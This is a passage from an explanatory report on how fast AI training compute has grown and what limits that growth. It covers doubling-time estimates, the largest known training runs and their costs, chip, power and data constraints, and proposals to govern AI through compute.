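| Sevilla and colleagues | 2016 to 2022 | 19 "large-scale" | 2.2× (1.4 to 2.9) | 10.7 months |
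| Sevilla and colleagues | 2016 to 2022 | the other 60 | 4.1× (2.9 to 6.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010 to May 2024 | all notable models | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010 to May 2024 | running top ten | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | about 2018 to May 2024 | top ten, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | about 2018 to May 2024 | top ten, with both | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 months |
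| Epoch AI | June 2017 to May 2024 | notable language models | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | mid-2020 to May 2024 | top ten language models | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI checked these rates by projecting the training compute of the largest model from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4-fold a year gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 5-fold gives 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

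The same calculation produces large errors with the older estimates. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives more than 30 times Gemini Ultra's training compute. The 10.7-month doubling time for large-scale models gives about a tenth of it, and a two-year doubling time gives about a fiftieth. Gemini Ultra's compute is itself an estimate, and a single model can't establish a growth rate, but errors this large in both directions suggest that none of the three doubling times described a lasting trend.

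The jump in the mid-2010s has better support than the idea of a separate era. Even without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting models ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP before the break and restarts at 10^21 after it, about 300 times higher. The architecture search and other projects of 2016 were also large, so DeepMind's Go programs were not alone. The size of the jump is uncertain, because each line is fitted to fewer than ten models, and Epoch AI found that adding a jump improved its own fit only when the two Go programs were included.

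Growth at the frontier probably slowed after the jump, from 7-fold a year to around 4-fold. Lohn read this as an early sign that rising costs and diminishing returns were weakening the drive for ever-larger models. So far it looks more like a one-time drop in the growth rate, since the compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

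## How fast is training compute growing now, and how large are the largest runs?

The figure of 5-fold growth a year comes from a dashboard that Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, and means that compute doubles every 5.2 months. The dashboard gives no margin of error, but a separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. After five years, 6-fold annual growth would lead to about 7.6 times as much compute as 4-fold annual growth.

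Epoch AI counts a language model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest language models by training compute when it came out. This is narrower than the definition used in the trends for the whole field, which covers the ten largest models of any kind.

The dashboard's update date is a poor guide to the age of its data. The dashboard doesn't list the models in the fit or give a cut-off date, but it does show that the trend among top-five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5-fold a year, that rise takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would end around September 2025. Since 10,000 is a round number, the true end date could be some months earlier or later, but a line running to November 2026 would have risen about 60,000-fold. The fit therefore probably includes few or no models from 2026, and the 5-fold rate describes growth up to about the end of 2025.

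### The largest known runs

Five models mark the growth since 2020. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70× |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4× |
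| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2× |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1.1× |

Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, and came out 5.1 years later:

1,700^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.3

The record therefore grew about 4.3-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval but below its central estimate.

The dashboard's factor of 10,000 is how much a line fitted to all the top-five models rose from the start of 2020. It is much larger than the factor of 1,700 between GPT-3 and Grok 4 because GPT-3 was far above the line. If the line ended at Grok 4's level, it would have started at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of what GPT-3 used.

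The record also depends heavily on xAI. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. In a list of very large models from mid-2025, Epoch AI's highest estimate for any other developer is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI labels that figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. From GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4, training compute grew only about 3.5-fold a year.

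Before xAI took the lead, the established developers had kept pace with the field. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the training compute of the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had grown about 5-fold a year, and that of Meta's about 7-fold. The intervals are wide (3 to 10 for OpenAI and 5 to 10 for Meta), but growth at the frontier clearly came from established companies as well as from new ones outspending them.

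### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

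OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision figure that probably comes from its test scores. The hardware evidence points higher, and Epoch AI said it knew more about the cluster and the length of training than about the number of FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, the low and high ends of its estimates for chips and days give:

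- 40,000 chips for 90 days: about 9 × 10^25 FLOP
- 100,000 chips for 165 days: about 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI gives no such range for GPT-5, so its conclusion tells us which run was probably larger but not by how much.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use more post-training to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that, at that point, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

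Tripling post-training also took far less extra compute than tripling pre-training would have, because post-training had started so small. If a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training, tripling pre-training takes another 200 units, while tripling post-training takes another 2. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, which would cut the total in this example from 101 units to about 11. It calls this estimate rough because the data were limited and the saving varied between tests.

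These methods let OpenAI build a better model with less compute, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time to apply them to GPT-4.5. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks over and over, and each attempt takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Developers also need to test the methods and prepare suitable tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

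OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run. Epoch AI is less sure of this, because OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then used it to train a smaller, cheaper one. Epoch AI's whole explanation is an outsider's inference, but it fits what other developers were doing. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5-fold a year would have multiplied it by about 56. The frontier trend follows the largest models, which were often not the best-performing ones.

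### Was Epoch AI right about GPT-6?

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that developers can expand post-training without adding much to total compute only while post-training is small. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and each further tripling would at least double the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected post-training to grow this fast for little more than a year, after which developers would go back to increasing total training compute. It added that a shortage of good text for pre-training, or of tasks for reinforcement learning, could prevent this.

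OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company described it as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the number of GPUs but declined to discuss the model's size or design.

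So the prediction was probably right, although OpenAI hasn't given a figure in FLOP and "largest" could refer to the number of chips. The type of chip used makes the prediction more likely to be right. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had used Grace Blackwell hardware, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. These chips are roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would exceed the low estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about two weeks and the high estimate in just over two months.

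Under the same assumptions, Astra used very roughly 6 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP if the run took 90 to 165 days, as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. That is more than Grok 4 used, but less than the roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP that the largest run would have reached by September 2026 if compute had grown 5-fold a year since Grok 4. This gap is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because OpenAI may have trained for longer or used faster, less precise arithmetic, and another company may have trained a larger model.

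### What the final run leaves out

When post-training took about 1% of the compute, it hardly mattered whether an estimate included it, but now leaving it out can make a difference. The rule of six, applied to a model's pre-training tokens, doesn't count reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model. Even 30% is small compared with the usual uncertainty about a closed model's training compute, but if post-training grew to match pre-training, the rule would leave out half the total.

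Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, and this inference uses chips less fully than ordinary training. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pre-training. A developer that divided its chip time equally between the two would therefore do a third of its FLOP in reinforcement learning. An outsider who assumed the pre-training rate for the whole run would overestimate the total FLOP by a third.

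Training compute is harder to count when a model trains on synthetic data, meaning material that a model has generated. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP training a large model, has it write text, and then spends 10^25 FLOP training a smaller model on that text. The smaller model's training compute could be counted as 10^25 FLOP, or as 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the larger model's training is included. Neither figure includes the compute used to generate the text. Epoch AI raises this problem but does not settle it.

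Outsiders often can't tell how much a model's training relied on other models. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, has said that the company did not use a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few developers are so specific. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, but did not say how much compute those models used.

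Experiments are a much larger omission. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's estimate. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took up about a tenth of the research and development spending, which makes them about 7% of the total. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI spread some of its research costs over. The 7% is therefore approximate, but any plausible correction would still leave final runs with a small share.

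In 2025, OpenAI's division of compute changed to about half for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its total capacity was growing so fast that spending on research and development still rose, to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less.

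By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Half of that capacity, at 30% utilisation, performs about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. OpenAI could therefore have trained a much larger model if it had put off other work. The size of a final run depends partly on the developer's priorities, so the largest run could grow suddenly if a developer moved chips from experiments to training.

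### How much developers disclose

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and training tokens and the total compute. The company published none of these for GPT-4 and has given only an approximate number of chips for Astra.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows how far outsiders have to rely on inference. It contains 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI rated its evidence as follows:

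| Rating | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Epoch AI took only one of the figures, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer's announcement. Most of the other high-precision estimates are based on parameter and token counts. For the two Grok models, Epoch AI used the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. The record since early 2025 therefore depends partly on what xAI has said about its own models.

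Some of the other estimates are based on very little evidence. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 and presumably used at least as much compute.

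Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they spend extra compute on each answer and their scores may relate differently to training compute. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

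The lack of compute estimates has become a bigger problem as most frontier models have become reasoning models. Costa found no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026 in his sample. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work. But neither Epoch AI's *Our latest work* nor its *Data Insights* lists an estimate of training compute for a closed model from 2026. A backlog is unlikely to be the reason, since Epoch AI says it generally adds major models to its database within two weeks.

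In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would have grown more than eightfold between Grok 4's release and November 2026, without a public estimate of its size. If secrecy limits Epoch AI to estimating the smaller or more open models of 2026, adding them to the trend estimate will also make growth at the frontier look slower than it was.

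## What has driven the growth, and how long can it last?

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, so growth in compute comes from the same three factors. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time.

| Factor | Growth a year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of the growth |
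|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

The factors multiply to give growth of about 3.65-fold a year. A product can't be split into shares directly, but logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41 = 0.228 + 0.185 + 0.149 = 0.562 = log 3.65

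The number of chips therefore accounts for 0.228 / 0.562, or 41%, of the growth. (The shares in the table add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Epoch AI's direct estimate of compute growth for these models is higher, at 4.17-fold a year. The two figures differ because developers don't disclose all three factors for every model, so each trend is based on a different set of models. Among models with data on all three, the product of the factors grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

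Faster chips thus explain only about a quarter of the growth. The rest came from using more chips for longer, which costs more money.

### What the largest runs cost

A developer can reuse its chips after a training run, so the price of the hardware overstates the cost of the run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar, keeping about 72% of its price after a year. On this basis, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

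*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. (An earlier version gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.) Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates makes them about twice as expensive, but the growth rate is nearly the same, at 2.5-fold a year. Excluding Google's models changes the growth rate more, to about 3-fold a year. Those models ran on chips that Google doesn't sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips cost.

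These figures cover only the final training run. For four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff. Staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, and energy for 2 to 6%.

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a faster rate of cost growth, 3.5-fold a year, but no start date or method. The figure appears next to the 5-fold annual growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020, so it probably covers the same models and years. The two rates are consistent, because the dashboard also shows performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and 5 / 1.49 is about 3.4. Cottier and colleagues' data start in 2016, include other kinds of model and end before the large training runs of 2024 and 2025.

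Judging by individual models, training costs appear to have grown faster since 2020 than the 2.4-fold a year that Epoch AI still gives as the overall trend. In Epoch AI's table of costs, GPT-3 cost $2 million and Grok 4 cost $500 million, in 2023 dollars, which is growth of 2.9-fold a year. Five years after Grok 4, the largest run would cost about $40 billion if costs grew 2.4-fold a year and about $260 billion if they grew 3.5-fold.

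### Why runs can't keep getting longer

The length of training runs is limited because hardware and algorithms keep improving. A developer that starts too early is stuck with older chips and methods, and a rival that starts later can overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) estimated that runs were unlikely to last more than 14 to 15 months for this reason.

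The trade-off has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and fixes its hardware and methods when it starts. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L produces useful work in proportion to:

L × e^(−gL)

The first term increases with the length of the run, L, while the second decreases as the run starts earlier. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI now assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is therefore 1/1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

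This matches Epoch AI's current estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the 2022 version of *The longest training run*, the limit on a run's length was 3.6 years if only hardware improved, and 2.5 months if hardware and algorithms improved and budgets grew. Epoch AI now gives less weight to growing budgets, because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started.

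If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of 5-fold. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed that runs would last at most a year and found a similar drop, from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold. The slowdown could be gradual. In a forecast of power demand, Epoch AI expected run lengths to grow by 10 to 20% a year through 2030.

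### The supply of chips

Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips, but the largest runs are already growing faster than the chip supply. The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

If the world's installed computing capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, 5-fold annual growth in training compute requires the largest run to use a growing share of all chips. That share must grow about 1.4-fold a year (5 / (2.5 × 1.4)) while runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, and must double every year once runs stop lengthening.

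One training run's share of the world's AI compute is still small enough to double several times. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the equivalent of very roughly 250,000 H100s. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Astra's cluster was about 1.6% of that total, and about 14% of the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the time. If the share doubled every year, within three years one run would need as large a share as OpenAI used for all its work in 2025, and within six years it would need the whole world's supply.

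The leading developers can also take chips from the rest of the industry. The median estimates by Epoch AI for the five largest users are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million, or 38% of You's total of 16 million. That total assumes chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the developers' share rises to about half.

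The remaining room could disappear quickly. In You's example, if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip production.

Training also competes with inference for the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. According to You, the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, mainly because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

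### What one large site could train

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100 and 35% utilisation, a run that occupied the whole site for 100 days would perform:

1.5 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about nine times the training compute of Grok 4. If the compute of the largest training run grew 5-fold a year, it would reach that level about 16 months after Grok 4, in late November 2026. A 100-day run that started in November 2026 would finish slightly behind the trend. The nine-fold figure is also likely too high, because SpaceXAI rents out part of the site.

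The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth under known plans would be slower. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's list, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. An increase from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is about 2.2-fold a year. Existing sites could still expand beyond their known plans, but a new site on this scale takes about two years to build, so a rival to Hyperion would probably have to be under construction already.

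Developers can get around the limits of one site by training across several, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Who pays for the chips

Most of the money comes from a few technology companies that build data centres and rent out computing power. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, was growing about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from*. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

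The companies can continue beyond that point by borrowing or selling shares, but this gives investors a direct say in how fast spending grows. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity, and Amazon has sold bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

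Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If spending on chips leveled off too, the capacity sold each year would grow only about as fast as performance per dollar, roughly 1.5-fold a year. That capacity now grows 2.5-fold a year.

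These forecasts may well be too low. In January 2026, analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for the year, and by July they expected $730 billion. The companies that use the chips are also raising their budgets quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

Even so, sustaining today's growth would soon require very large sums. By You's calculation, once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, growing their compute 4-fold a year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. He thinks spending could grow that fast from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

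### Power

In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, researchers estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
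| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would likely be possible, and that power would probably be the first obstacle.

The power needed for a frontier run has doubled every year, according to Epoch AI. It has grown more slowly than compute because chips became more efficient, developers switched to less precise numbers and runs got longer. A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it draws less power. Once runs reach their maximum length, that saving will stop growing.

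Forecasts of the power needed in 2030 are fairly close together. In a joint study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, said the leading cluster in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. For comparison, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts when it was the largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI.

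Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the available power was probably too low. It put the power for AI in US data centres at about 30 gigawatts in 2030, with 10 gigawatts going to the best-supplied company, which could use about 8 for a single training run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that forecast is right, OpenAI will reach 10 gigawatts about three years earlier than Epoch AI expected of any company, although some of its sites are outside the United States.

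Developers that plan ahead can also get more power. Epoch AI estimated that they could build large gas or solar plants within three to five years, and that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the GPUs would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs. Shortages of equipment or grid connections could still delay these projects.

### Data and communication between chips

Larger runs need more training data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. It also estimated that images, audio and video could triple the supply. After adjusting for data quality and repeated use, it expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available.

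The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, but the corresponding training runs differ in compute by a factor of more than 3,000. Under the rule of six, compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, and developers usually increase both together. Compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the data, so a tenfold error in the data estimate becomes about a hundredfold error in the largest possible run. Data is unlikely to stop growth at today's scale, but the estimate is too uncertain for a useful prediction of when it might. The estimate also has little bearing on reinforcement learning, which depends more on a supply of suitable tasks than on text.

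The time needed to move data between chips may become a problem earlier. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that data movement starts to limit training beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At 2 × 10^31 FLOP, runs would hit a "latency wall", where steps that must happen in sequence take too long however many chips a developer adds. The lower figure is 40 times Grok 4's compute and a tenth of the run that Epoch AI had called feasible for 2030. Developers might overcome the limit by training with much larger batches, so that each chip does more work between exchanges.

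### Earlier forecasts of the end

People have predicted the end of this growth since OpenAI first described it. In 2018, Ryan Carey argued that the trend would run into physical and financial limits within the decade, according to a guest post by Ben Garfinkel for the research project AI Impacts. Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion in 2022.

OpenAI's rate did not last, as predicted, but training compute kept growing rapidly. When Google published PaLM in April 2022, it was the largest language model in Epoch AI's cost table. Just over three years later, Grok 4 used 200 times as much compute, so compute grew about 5-fold a year.

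Growth slowed around 2018, after AlphaGo Zero, but not because of the kind of limit Carey had described. Developers turned out to be able to spend far more than the slowdown suggested. The largest runs then used hardware worth only a few million dollars, according to OpenAI, whereas the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion.

Garfinkel, by contrast, took OpenAI's data as a reason to expect AI progress to slow once compute growth did. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, he reasoned, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Compute growth did slow, but progress doesn't appear to have. Epoch AI's index of test scores has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

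A later forecast of slower growth has also been too low so far. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, an essay using data up to 2023, projected that training compute would grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade if the current pace continued. Measured from GPT-4, that is roughly 2.5-fold a year. Grok 4, released little more than two years after GPT-4, used 24 times as much compute, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year.

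### Can growth continue to 2030?

*AI in 2030* repeats Epoch AI's case for continued growth and argues that compute, investment, data and energy can all stay on their current trends until 2030. It considers the most credible reasons for a break in these trends to be a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automated research.

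You, writing for the same organisation, is more sceptical. He expects that within a few years the leading developers will either have to slow their growth in compute or come to dominate the industry. He doesn't predict that progress will stop, since even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 could come true even if growth slowed considerably from 5-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year to get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030, or 3-fold a year to get there by the end of 2030.

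At 35% utilisation and the 8.6-month limit, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 26 million H100-equivalents, seven times the planned capacity of Hyperion. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year for four years, the larger cluster would cost about $260 billion. Training with 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's speed, would halve that. Analysts expect the five big technology companies to spend about $1.2 trillion in 2030, so together they could afford such a cluster, but a single developer would have to secure about a tenth to a fifth of their combined spending that year.

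## Why do some researchers want to govern AI through compute?

Only a few companies can pay for the chips, power and buildings that the largest training runs need. Some researchers think this gives governments an opportunity to govern AI, because officials could find and count chips much more easily than ideas or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the case in detail. Its 19 authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, several universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagree about which of the policies it discusses would be desirable.

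Regulators usually act when a company sells a product, or after the product has caused harm. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is too late for the most dangerous AI models. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it on relatively few chips, so officials can't reliably find every user. Even if a developer keeps its model private, hackers may steal it. Some harms would also spread far from the computer running the model, for example if someone used it to design a pathogen. Training needs far more hardware than running a single copy, so it is easier to find and stop.

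### Four properties of compute

Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre with heavy cooling and a large power supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Datasets and algorithms are files, which people can copy without leaving any sign an outsider could see. But a satellite image shows only the building, and most data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI. A determined owner could also hide chips underground or inside a factory.

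Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two people can't use the same capacity at the same time. A published dataset or algorithm, however, is easy to copy, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and communication rates. No comparable unit exists for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. Researchers' skill is even harder to measure, because citation counts differ between fields and favour older scientists.

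Finally, a few companies control the supply chain. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new supplier could not appear quickly.

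Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model itself:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

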